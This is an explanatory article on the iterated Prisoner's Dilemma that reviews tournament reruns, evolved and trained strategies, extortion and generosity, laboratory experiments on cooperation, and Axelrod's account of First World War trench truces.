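Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's program, k42r, won 31%, and seven others shared the rest. The average scores were close, at 2.878 points a round for tit-for-tat and 2.861 for k42r. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one but far from certain. The largest change near the top was that the original runner-up, a program by Danny Champion, fell to 12th. Knight and colleagues corrected an error in its code that could carry a variable's value over from one match to the next, but they could not tell whether the error had affected the original result.

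Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it also has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks whether the partner appears to choose at random or defect most of the time, and starts defecting if so. These precautions were of limited use in Axelrod's tournament, where the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate with it.

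Knight and colleagues then tested what would have happened if up to four more programs had entered, using every combination from a pool of 209. Tit-for-tat still won most of these tournaments, from 61% with three newcomers to 85% with one. Most of its partners were still the original entries, so these wins are limited evidence that tit-for-tat is robust. In a blog post, Knight (2025) argues that Axelrod's field suited tit-for-tat especially well and that generalising from it is a mistake.

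### Mistakes and trained strategies

When each move had a 1% chance of going wrong, average cooperation among the original programs fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat dropped below k42r, which came tenth. The theory of errors predicts this, since two tit-for-tat players keep punishing each other after a single slip. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues say the test is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have allowed for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

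They also ran a tournament with 272 strategies by adding the original entries to a modern software library. The best original entry, k42r, came 16th, and automated training had produced eleven of the top 15 strategies. Average cooperation was 63%. The original entries did better when moves could go wrong. The best of them came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%, which suggests that some of the original entrants had built in safeguards against such errors, though their own tournament hardly tested them.

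Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained such strategies in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, starting with general designs such as lookup tables, small neural networks and machines with a fixed number of internal states. An algorithm then varied the settings and kept those that scored best against a large collection of opponents. The most successful lookup table uses the partner's first two moves and both players' last two moves. These six moves have 64 possible combinations, and the table prescribes a response to each. The partner's opening moves help the program identify what kind of partner it has.

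In a tournament with 176 strategies, trained ones took the top 11 places. The best of them do not defect first and cooperate fully with other strong strategies, but gain their advantage by exploiting weak ones. One trained strategy that remembers only the last round always cooperates after mutual cooperation and always defects again after exploiting a cooperator. Tit-for-tat would return to cooperation in the second case, giving up the chance of further gains. But the training opponents came from the same library as the tournament opponents, so the trained strategies' lead shows that adapting to known opponents helps. It is weaker evidence of how they would do against new ones.

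### Short matches and heavy noise

Glynatsi and Knight (2020) varied the conditions more widely in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*. They ran 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, and randomly varied the number of entrants, the noise level, and either the match length or the chance of a match ending. In tournaments without noise and with a fixed number of rounds, tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the rankings.

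When matches could end after any round, strategies that mostly defect took the top places, and always defecting came second overall. Glynatsi and Knight drew the chance of ending uniformly between 0 and 1, so δ was below 1/2 in half of these tournaments, where even Grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation under the standard payoffs. Defecting strategies became dominant once the chance of ending exceeded about 10%, well before cooperation becomes impossible in theory. But a reciprocator in a mixed field loses the first round to every defector, and short matches leave it few rounds to recover the loss. When the chance of ending was below 10%, trained strategies and strategies that never forgive, such as Grim trigger, did best.

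The rankings from tournaments with noise are compatible with an advantage for forgiveness when mistakes are rare. Over the full range of noise levels, the leaders included tit for two tats and a program that defects in every sixth round regardless of its partner. They ranked high because of tournaments in which more than half of all moves went wrong, so that programs tended to do the opposite of what their authors intended. In the tournaments with less noise, the leaders included Grim trigger, a tit-for-tat variant that can turn to permanent defection, and programs that choose among a team of other strategies. Even in these tournaments, about a quarter of moves went wrong on average. When mistakes are this frequent, a defection is weak evidence about the partner's strategy, and forgiving it does little to restore cooperation.

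Glynatsi and Knight later published a revised version of the study with Harper. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that the winners were nice and reciprocal, as Axelrod had found, but also clever, slightly envious and able to adapt to their surroundings. Axelrod had advised players against envy and had seen no benefit in complexity.

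### What a tournament ranking depends on

The ranking in a tournament can depend on which strategies enter. Suppose an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector and a tit-for-tat player each meet all three strategies, including their own, at δ = 0.9. The defector scores 50 against the cooperator, 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against another defector, for a total of 74. Tit-for-tat totals 69 and the cooperator 60. Adding a Grim trigger player, which behaves much like tit-for-tat, puts tit-for-tat ahead of the defector. The defector gains 14 and reaches 88, while tit-for-tat gains 30 and reaches 99.

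Larger tournaments can show the same effect. To avoid choosing entrants by hand, Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered all 32 deterministic strategies that use only the two players' last moves. Always defecting won, because many of these strategies do not react to defection. In a 2004 tournament, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another, and most of them sacrificed points to help a few. Three of the team's programs took the top places.

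Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from Axelrod's first tournament to test a different format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. The entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30%, and another nice program won 25%. Both rivals had beaten tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595 in the original tournament, which is the result when a program cooperates with tit-for-tat for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. Those 5 points decide the result between finalists that otherwise cooperate, but gaining them depends on knowing when the match will end.

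They also ranked the programs by the number of partners they outscored, which put tit-for-tat last. This objection is weaker, at least for selfish players, who gain nothing by beating their partner. Always defecting ensures that no partner scores higher. In the tournament run by Harper and colleagues, it outscored about 162 of 175 opponents but did not reach the top 15 by points.

A tournament can therefore show how a strategy performs against particular partners under particular rules. It can also refute general claims, such as that only complicated programs can do well. It cannot identify the best strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because none exists. A designer who wants to use the results has to ask whether the agent's likely partners resemble the entrants, especially in how many retaliate, make mistakes or cooperate unconditionally.

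### How reciprocators invade defectors

In an evolving population, the mix of partners depends on which strategies succeeded earlier. Axelrod simulated this by giving each program in the second tournament copies in proportion to its score, and repeating the process for 1,000 generations. Tit-for-tat led from the start and was still growing faster than any other program at the end. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top 15 that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs, then died out as they disappeared. Mathieu and Delahaye found the same pattern among their 32 strategies, where always defecting won the tournament but could not survive the evolutionary competition.

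Axelrod's simulation started with many cooperative programs. It is harder to explain how reciprocity could begin among defectors. At δ = 0.9, a constant defector surrounded by others of its kind earns 10 per match, while a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9, because it loses the first round. A single reciprocator therefore fails. Axelrod and Hamilton argued in 1981 that a cluster could succeed, for example a group of relatives or neighbours who often meet one another. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 from a match between them. If a share q of their matches is with each other, they do better than the surrounding defectors when

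30q + 9(1 − q) > 10,

so q only has to exceed 1/21, or about 5%. Without clustering, tit-for-tat players have to make up more than 1/17 of the population, since the defectors then meet and exploit them too.

Defectors, by contrast, do worse when they cluster. In a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 30 from each other, a constant defector earns 14 against a tit-for-tat player and 10 against another defector.

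### From tit-for-tat to more forgiving strategies

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied what happens after tit-for-tat has become established in populations where players respond unreliably and new strategies can appear. In their simulations, published in 1992, each player had one fixed probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. Strategies close to constant defection spread first, by exploiting players who did not retaliate. Once those players had nearly disappeared, a small group close to tit-for-tat grew and displaced the defectors. Generous tit-for-tat players, who cooperated after about a third of their partners' defections, then replaced tit-for-tat.

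This order follows from the payoffs. Two generous players recover from occasional mistakes, so they earn more from each other than two tit-for-tat players do. But generous players do badly when they are rare among defectors. In a long match against a constant defector, a player who forgives a third of defections averages 0.67 per round and the defector 2.33. Generous players therefore have to make up a third of a mixed population before they do better than the defectors. Tit-for-tat players lose only the first round to a defector, so in long matches a small minority of them is enough. Nowak and Sigmund concluded that tit-for-tat is a turning point in the evolution of cooperation, not its end point.

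In 1993 they allowed players to respond to their own last move as well, and win-stay, lose-shift often took over. Its advantage is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. After defecting against one by accident, a win-stay, lose-shift player gets 5 points and keeps defecting until the next mistake. If mistakes are rare, it averages 4 points a round over a long match, and the unconditional cooperator averages 1.5. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot spread among win-stay, lose-shift players, although they can spread among generous tit-for-tat players, who treat them almost as well as they treat each other.

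Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against constant defectors, however. It cooperates every second round, so it averages 0.5 per round while the defector averages 3. It does well only in a population where retaliators have already removed most defectors. With the standard payoffs, the defector's 3 also equals the most that two win-stay, lose-shift players can each average against each other. Players can break this tie by occasionally defecting again after mutual defection. If they do so 10% of the time, for instance, a constant defector averages about 2.9.

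### Why no strategy is safe from every invasion

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can drive out any small group of mutants that use another strategy. The mutants must either earn less against residents than residents earn against each other, or earn the same against residents but less against other mutants than residents do. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no deterministic strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable when future payoffs matter enough.

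Tit-for-tat illustrates the problem. Suppose a few players of tit for two tats appear in a tit-for-tat population. Everyone cooperates, so the two types earn the same. Then a third type appears that defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player alternates retaliation with the newcomer and earns about 23.7, while a tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the first defection and earns 27. Tit for two tats therefore spreads. The newcomers earn about 26.3 against tit-for-tat but 32 against tit for two tats. Once tit for two tats exceeds about 65% of the population, the newcomers average more than the 30 that the other players earn from each other.

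The proof generalizes this idea. Two strategies may behave identically towards each other and differ only in how they respond to a third. Since no strategy responds best to every possible third strategy, some combination of mutants can favour a replacement for the resident.

Cooperation can also end more abruptly. Without mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players in a population of only these two types, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. A constant defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player. When unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population, a defector averages more than the 30 that the other players earn, and defectors can invade. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen showed in 2018 that for every equilibrium of the repeated game, some sequence of mutants leads away from it, often because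 one mutant spreads by chance and lets the next one invade. In their simulations, populations moved repeatedly between equilibria with more and less cooperation.

Mistakes remove some of these ties because they lead players to use every part of their strategies, which is why win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable. But in a finite population, even a stable strategy may eventually be replaced by chance, so the practical question is how long a population stays cooperative and how quickly it recovers.

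### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who remembers only one round can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. They called such strategies zero-determinant, after a step in their proof. Some are extortionate. Suppose Bob cooperates with the following probabilities.

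| Last round | Bob cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 |
| Bob cooperated, Ann defected | 1/2 |
| Bob defected, Ann cooperated | 1/3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long match, Bob's surplus above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then always twice Ann's. The reason is that his rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever, so the expected changes in it must average zero. After mutual cooperation, his probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 8/9, a change of −1/9. In the other three cases, in the order of the table, the changes are −1/2, +1/3 and 0. Each of these equals

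[(Bob's payoff − 1) − 2 × (Ann's payoff − 1)] / 18

for the round in question. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is (2 − 4)/18 = −1/9. Since the changes average zero, so does the expression in brackets.

If Ann always defects, both players average 1. If she cooperates at random half the time, Bob averages about 2.47 and she averages 1.74. If she always cooperates, Bob averages 3.5 and she averages 2.25, the most she can earn against him. If Ann is selfish and takes Bob's strategy as fixed, she should therefore always cooperate, even though Bob earns more. If she can influence his choice of strategy, she may do better by refusing to, much as a bargainer might reject an unequal offer.

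Extortioners win matches but do poorly in populations. When two extortioners play each other, each must get twice the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they end up defecting. An extortioner also averages 1 against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat keeps the two players' payoffs equal. Against a generous tit-for-tat player who forgives a third of defections, an extortioner averages 2.71 and the generous player 1.85. But generous players earn 3 from each other, so an extortioner in a generous population does worse than the residents. Extortioners earn only 1 from each other, so a generous newcomer to their population earns more than they do and spreads. Generous tit-for-tat thus displaces extortion whether it starts as the resident or the newcomer, even though it loses every match against an extortioner.

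In the tournament of 176 strategies, the library's extortion strategies outscored around 150 partners each, but none reached the top 15 by total points. Mathieu and Delahaye found that extortion strategies also failed in evolutionary competition, because strategies designed to earn more than their partners lose the benefits of cooperation.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin identified a generous counterpart in 2013. A player using a generous zero-determinant strategy cooperates after mutual cooperation and accepts the larger share of the loss if payoffs fall below 3. In one version, Bob always cooperates if Ann has just cooperated. If she has just defected, he cooperates with probability 1/8 if he cooperated in that round and 1/4 if he did not. Whatever Ann does, Bob's average payoff then falls short of 3 by twice as much as hers. If she always defects, she averages 1.89 and Bob averages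 0.78. She would get 3 by cooperating, so she has a selfish reason to do so. Bob loses nothing when his partner is equally generous.

Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies of this kind resist replacement and can displace uncooperative zero-determinant strategies in all but the smallest populations. Extortion is favoured in a population of two, where a player can get ahead only by outscoring the other. In a large population, almost all of a player's competitors are people other than its current partner, so total payoff matters more than outscoring that partner. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin to Axelrod's second field, the generous strategy described above came first, ahead of k42r, generous tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat.

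### Large populations and the way strategies spread

Many simulations have found lasting cooperation only when help gives the recipient much more than the helper gives up. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, reports that this limit largely disappears in large populations with frequent mutation. In each generation of the model, every player has a long match with at least one randomly chosen partner. Each player then has a small chance of adopting a random new strategy. Otherwise, the player compares scores with another player and tends to copy the other's strategy if it did better.

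With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, populations remained at low payoffs in many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, they reached the maximum payoff in every version, even when players remembered only one round. Some populations of 1,000 or more cooperated at high rates even when the helper gave up 99.7% of what the recipient gained.

In a population of defectors, frequent mutation produces strategies similar to tit-for-tat more often, so an invading cluster forms sooner. In a cooperative population, the usual danger is drift towards too much leniency. Nowak found that frequent mutation slows this drift in large populations by maintaining a variety of strategies, but shortens cooperative periods in a population of 100. Above a mutation rate of about 5%, selection can no longer keep up with mutation even in the larger population, and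 cooperation declines.

These results weaken the claim that reciprocity needs a favourable ratio of costs to benefits, but the simulations favoured reciprocity in other ways. Matches were effectively endless, the minimum error rate was only 1 move in 10,000, and new strategies were biased towards response probabilities close to 0 or 1. Without that bias, the population reached the maximum in few of the games.

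Most models also fix how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let this sensitivity evolve. The noise affects how players revise their strategies, not how they carry out their moves. In most one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, sensitivity kept increasing, and average payoffs fell as players got better at learning that defection earns more. Repetition can change this when players choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection for a whole match, depending on how much they discount the future. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to use either strategy. In one-shot games with the same structure, Couto and colleagues found that more sensitive learners settled on mutual cooperation more often.

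## Experiments with people and records from the field

Simulated populations contain only the strategies and learning rules that a researcher gives them, whereas people in a laboratory choose their own strategies and have to guess what strangers will do. Since nobody can play forever, experimenters end each match at random. After every round, a computer starts another with probability δ, which the participants know.

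Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. First-round cooperation in their experiment was 19% when δ was about 0.1 and 36% when it was about 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, suggest that the effect was small because participants played only one match under each condition and so had too little practice. Using data from later experiments, they estimate that the same change in δ would raise cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first match, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

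### When a cooperative equilibrium is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 matches each, every one with a randomly chosen partner. Defecting on a cooperator earned 50 points, mutual defection 25 and cooperating with a defector 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 points, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. Each student played under only one of the six combinations.

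When the reward was 32 and δ was 1/2, cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and students' first-round cooperation fell from 29% early in the session to about 6% after 110 rounds of play. In the other five combinations of reward and δ, a cooperative equilibrium existed, but average cooperation rose only from 39% to 50%, and in eight of the 15 sessions it was lower in the last match than in the first.

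The existence of a cooperative equilibrium predicts behaviour poorly because permanent defection is an equilibrium too. The threshold for Grim trigger also assumes that Ann is sure Bob will play it. If she instead thinks he is equally likely to play Grim trigger or always defect, her total payoffs are as follows.

| Ann's strategy | Bob plays Grim trigger | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
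| Always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

With equal weights on the two columns, the terms in δP cancel, and Grim trigger is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) + S ≥ T + P/(1 − δ).

Rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperative equilibrium exists when δ is at least 0.5, but δ must be at least 0.6 for cooperation to be what game theorists call risk-dominant. The condition for risk dominance is the same for tit-for-tat, which earns the same as Grim trigger against either of Bob's strategies.

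Unlike the existence threshold, the threshold at even odds depends on S, the payoff for being exploited. If S fell from 0 to −3, the existence threshold would stay at 0.5, but the threshold at even odds would rise to 0.75. In experiments by Matthias Blonski and colleagues, changing S affected cooperation, which the existence threshold alone cannot explain.

Even odds are an arbitrary choice, so a more informative measure is how likely Ann must think it is that Bob will play Grim trigger before she would do so herself. This probability is

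(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P)].

With the standard payoffs, for example, it is 20% at δ = 0.75. The next table gives this figure for each of the six combinations in the experiment, along with the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a match.

| Reward | δ | Probability needed | First match | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | No probability is enough | 34% | 10% |
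| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

The probability needed hardly predicts behaviour in the first match, but predicts it well once students have experience. In the two combinations with a cooperative equilibrium that was not risk-dominant, first-round cooperation fell from 31% to 22% over the session. In the three where it was risk-dominant, cooperation rose from 47% to 71%, but it fell in three of those nine sessions, so risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either.

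Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. By the seventh match, 56% of participants cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk-dominant and 16% where it was not. Cooperation rates varied widely even where cooperation was risk-dominant. In two experiments with a δ of 0.875, for example, 86% cooperated in one and about a third in the other. Participants lost much more by being exploited in the second, so they had to think a partner at least 35% likely to play Grim trigger to expect to gain from cooperating, compared with 5% in the first.

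This explanation requires people to have reasonable beliefs about their partners. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they expected their partners to do. Participants' beliefs about the partner's next move were generally accurate, but their beliefs about the partner's overall strategy varied substantially, which helps to explain why people facing the same payoffs choose differently.

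These beliefs also change with experience, which is partly a matter of chance. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start a match by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely after a 15-round match than after a 5-round one. Groups playing by the same rules can therefore diverge in how much they cooperate.

### Which strategies people use

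Researchers can observe players' moves but not their strategies, so two Grim trigger players who never defect leave the same record as two unconditional cooperators. To estimate the strategies, Dal Bó and Fréchette listed six candidates and assumed that each student kept to one of them, with occasional mistakes. They then calculated which mix of strategies made the observed moves most likely. Always defect and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80% of the data from later matches.

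The estimated shares of cooperative strategies depend heavily on which candidate strategies are included. For a reward of 40 and a δ of 3/4, the original estimate was 30% unconditional cooperators, 27% Grim trigger and 33% tit-for-tat. A later estimate from the same experiment, with eleven candidates, gave these strategies 0%, 4% and 21%. Both put constant defectors at 11%. The estimates therefore show more clearly how many people tried to cooperate than how they would have punished a defector.

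Dal Bó and Fréchette also asked participants to specify a complete strategy in advance. At a δ of 0.9 and with a high temptation to defect, 39% chose tit-for-tat, 17% Grim trigger and 14% always defect. These three strategies made up the majority in 15 of the 17 sets of results in their survey, whichever method the researchers used. Win-stay, lose-shift was never common, although it did very well in simulated evolution. People also relied on tit-for-tat even though it is not subgame perfect.

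### Known endings

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a game with a known last round. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared matches of fixed length with randomly ending matches of the same expected length. Cooperation was higher when the ending was random, as theory predicts, but people also cooperated in the early rounds of the fixed matches.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether people learn to reason backwards. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that players of a ten-round game planned to defect earlier as they gained experience, moving from about round 9 in the thirteenth match to round 7 in the twenty-fifth. James Andreoni and John Miller found in 1993 that the first defection instead came later as players gained experience.

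Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, resolved much of this disagreement by reanalysing five earlier experiments and running a new one. In the new experiment, students played up to 30 matches of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation relatively easy or difficult. By the end of the experiment, close to 90% cooperated in the first round of the easy eight-round game, compared with about 20% in the difficult four-round game.

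The other two versions changed the number of rounds but kept the risk of cooperating roughly the same. In both the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game, cooperating from the start was worthwhile if the partner was about 40% likely to play Grim trigger. First-round cooperation was statistically indistinguishable between the two games, mostly between 40% and 60%. It should have been higher in the eight-round game if people cooperated in long games because they could not reason back through many rounds.

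Embrey and colleagues found that two kinds of learning had opposite effects on the average round of first defection. Many beginners switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most settled on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperated until a chosen round or until their partner defected, then defected from then on. This reduced early defections, so the average first defection came later. But once players had established cooperation, they ended it earlier and earlier as they played more matches. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier with every ten matches.

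Cooperation was therefore unravelling slowly. The researchers fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 matches. Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three versions of the game. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could remain above 80% even after long experience, although it was still declining.

In 2017, Andrew Mao and colleagues ran a longer experiment in which 94 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. According to Embrey and colleagues, the first defection initially came earlier as participants played more matches, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of participants never defected before their partner did, even when this cost them significantly.

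These people resemble the committed tit-for-tat players in the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which selfish players cooperate until near the end because they might be facing such a player. Andreoni and Miller tested this by telling participants how likely they were to face a computer playing tit-for-tat. Cooperation was higher when the chance was 50% than when it was 0.1%. By the end of the session, in all the repeated versions, more than 60% cooperated in the first round of a game and fewer than 10% in the last.

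Reputation does not fully explain cooperation. In a 2015 experiment by Caleb Cox and colleagues, players who moved first could see how their partners had behaved in an earlier repeated game. This should have made it harder for a selfish partner to pose as a committed reciprocator, but cooperation increased. Cox and colleagues suggest that players decide how long to cooperate using simple guesses about their partners, without working out how their partners would reason about them.

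### Mistakes

Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied noise in 2012 by having a computer reverse each move with a fixed probability, usually one in eight. Players saw the moves the computer carried out but not what their partner had intended. Matches were expected to last eight rounds, so players would meet errors often.

When errors were possible, participants were more patient with apparent defections. Many waited for two or three in a row before retaliating, or returned to cooperation after a period of punishment. In the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, tit-for-tat and more complex cooperative strategies together account for 47% of behaviour in the version without errors and an average of 74% in the versions with them. Grim trigger and ordinary tit-for-tat became less common. Cooperation was about as high as predicted from the pooled data for the same payoffs without errors.

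These results support the theoretical case for forgiveness, though people mostly counted defections before retaliating, instead of forgiving each one with a fixed probability as a generous tit-for-tat player does. Counting lets a partner defect occasionally without punishment, as TESTER did against tit for two tats in Axelrod's second tournament.

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber later ran a version in which players also saw the move their partner had intended. Most responded to that move rather than the one the computer carried out. A fair-minded player might do this because an accident deserves no blame, but a selfish player should do it too, because an accident is no evidence of what the partner plans to do next.

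### Hidden actions

In theory, private monitoring makes reciprocity harder than public monitoring does. Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette compared three versions of the same game with a δ of 0.9. In the first, players saw each other's moves. In the second, each move produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both signals. In the third, each player saw only the signal of the other's move. Each pair of moves had the same expected payoffs in all three versions.

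First-round cooperation in the last four matches was 65% with accurate information, 73% with public signals and 61% with private signals. Players with private signals often waited for several bad signals before punishing, but once they started, they were less forgiving than players with public signals. They also coordinated their moves less well, as theory predicts, but still cooperated far more than one might expect given the theoretical difficulties. Each session had only 9 to 22 matches, so more experienced players might learn to exploit the delay in punishing.

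Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama tested a more specific prediction in 2011. In their game, δ was 0.967 and each player received a private signal that was correct either 90% or 60% of the time. If everyone played the best version of generous tit-for-tat, less accurate signals would require a stronger response to a bad signal, since otherwise defection would go unpunished too often. Players instead responded more strongly when signals were accurate. A bad signal then lowered the probability of cooperation by about 51 percentage points, compared with 17 when signals were inaccurate. First-round cooperation was 78% with accurate signals and 44% with inaccurate ones. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that about 43% would have cooperated in a one-shot game with these payoffs, so repetition may have added almost no cooperation when signals were inaccurate.

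In theory, players may also renegotiate a punishment that hurts them both. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti let players of a joint project communicate and then added the option of medium effort. If players avoided any punishment they would later want to cancel, adding this option should have reduced the highest effort they could sustain from high to medium. Players rarely chose medium effort, which is evidence against the strict theory. But they did favour shorter punishments in the version where concern about renegotiation should lead to them.

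### Anonymous strangers

John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested whether the threat of spreading defection sustains cooperation among strangers, as Kandori's theory allows. In groups of six and 14, each person met a random, unidentified partner in every round. δ was 0.9, high enough for a cooperative equilibrium in both group sizes. Cooperation fell towards the level expected in one-shot games, but rose slightly among people who kept the same partner for a whole match.

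Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found more cooperation in 2009 with groups of four, a δ of 0.95 and payoffs more favourable to cooperation. Cooperation remained stable over five matches, at a rate somewhat above what the pooled data would predict even for fixed pairs. It was lower in groups of 14 and closer to the one-shot level, but the data for that size came from only one match.

Differences in group size, payoffs, δ or other features could explain why the two studies disagree. A player in a group of four has a one-in-three chance of meeting the same person again in the next round, so groups this small are also a fairly mild test of cooperation between strangers. Evidence from larger groups gives little support to the idea that people spontaneously use contagion to enforce cooperation.

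### Self-interest or fairness

People may reciprocate because it pays, because they like to return kindness, or both. The last round can separate these motives, because a selfish player defects in it, while someone who values fairness may still repay a cooperator.

In 2012, Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let participants choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Some could also make their move depend on what their partner chose in that round. Participants cooperated more when the match would continue. Only a small share cooperated in a last round, even when their partner did. Luís Cabral and colleagues found the same last-round effect in a related game.

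Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand had the same participants play repeated games and divide money with someone who had no power to respond. Those who gave more also cooperated more in repeated games without a cooperative equilibrium, but no more than others when such an equilibrium existed. Most participants said their motive was to earn the most points in the long run. In their review of the research, Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation in repeated games is mainly strategic, but note that only one or a few studies have examined some of the relevant personal characteristics.

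Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed fairness as a motive more directly by pairing people with a computer program instead of another person. They told participants that the program played Grim trigger and reminded them in each round of its next move. With the payoffs in the experiment, a selfish player should cooperate throughout a match if δ is above 0.5 and defect throughout if it is below.

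People responded strongly to δ. Among 100 students, first-round cooperation rose from about 10% at a δ of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7. Among 149 online workers, it rose from 26% to 74%. Among other students, who played longer matches, it reached 78% at 0.85. But only 1% to 3% of people in the three groups made the best choice in every round. More than half of the first two groups cooperated at a δ of 0.4, even though defection paid more.

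Some mistakes were harder to explain. About half of the students in the first group cooperated at least once after they had triggered permanent defection, which could only lose them points. Others cooperated at first, then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. Students did this more often as they gained experience, although the chance of another round never changed. In a match between two people, a researcher could mistake the futile cooperation for forgiveness and the late defection for distrust of the partner.

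Participants also cooperated too much with a program in short games, which makes cooperation in such games weaker evidence of kindness. Around a quarter defected at a δ of 0.7 even though they faced no strategic risk, so that risk is not the only obstacle to cooperation. However, Duffy and colleagues used a fixed strategy that participants knew in full. People paired with an AI system that learns or chooses its own strategy would again have to guess how their partner would respond.

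In laboratory experiments with a continuing relationship, most cooperation is therefore consistent with imperfect self-interest. The main exception is the large minority in the month-long study who kept cooperating at a cost to themselves. They may have valued fairness or followed a rule that usually worked.

### Truces in the trenches

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer the payoffs as well as the strategies. Axelrod's best-known case comes from the Western Front in the First World War. In quiet sectors, soldiers on both sides often held their fire at mealtimes, shelled predictable places at regular hours, or aimed to miss. Axelrod relied largely on the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had collected accounts from soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs.

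Axelrod argued that opposing units faced a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each could gain by weakening the enemy, but both preferred mutual restraint to mutual attack. Since the same small units faced each other for weeks, either side could retaliate. Snipers sometimes showed their accuracy by repeatedly hitting the same spot on a wall, and a unit under attack might return two or three shots for each one it received. Units leaving a sector explained the local arrangements to their replacements, which extended the relationship beyond any one unit's stay.

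The way the truces ended also fits this account. Commanders could not easily check whether soldiers were shooting to kill, but they could order raids and demand prisoners or other proof. Soldiers could not hide restraint in a raid, and raids provoked retaliation, so the truces broke down.

The claim that soldiers gained by attacking is weak. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected that firing exposed a soldier to danger while any military benefit went mostly to the army as a whole. If soldiers were safer holding their fire whatever the enemy did, restraint was their best choice even in a single encounter, and they were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The main conflict of interest would then have been between soldiers and their commanders. Threats of retaliation could still have mattered, but the truces would not be evidence that reciprocity had overcome a temptation to defect.

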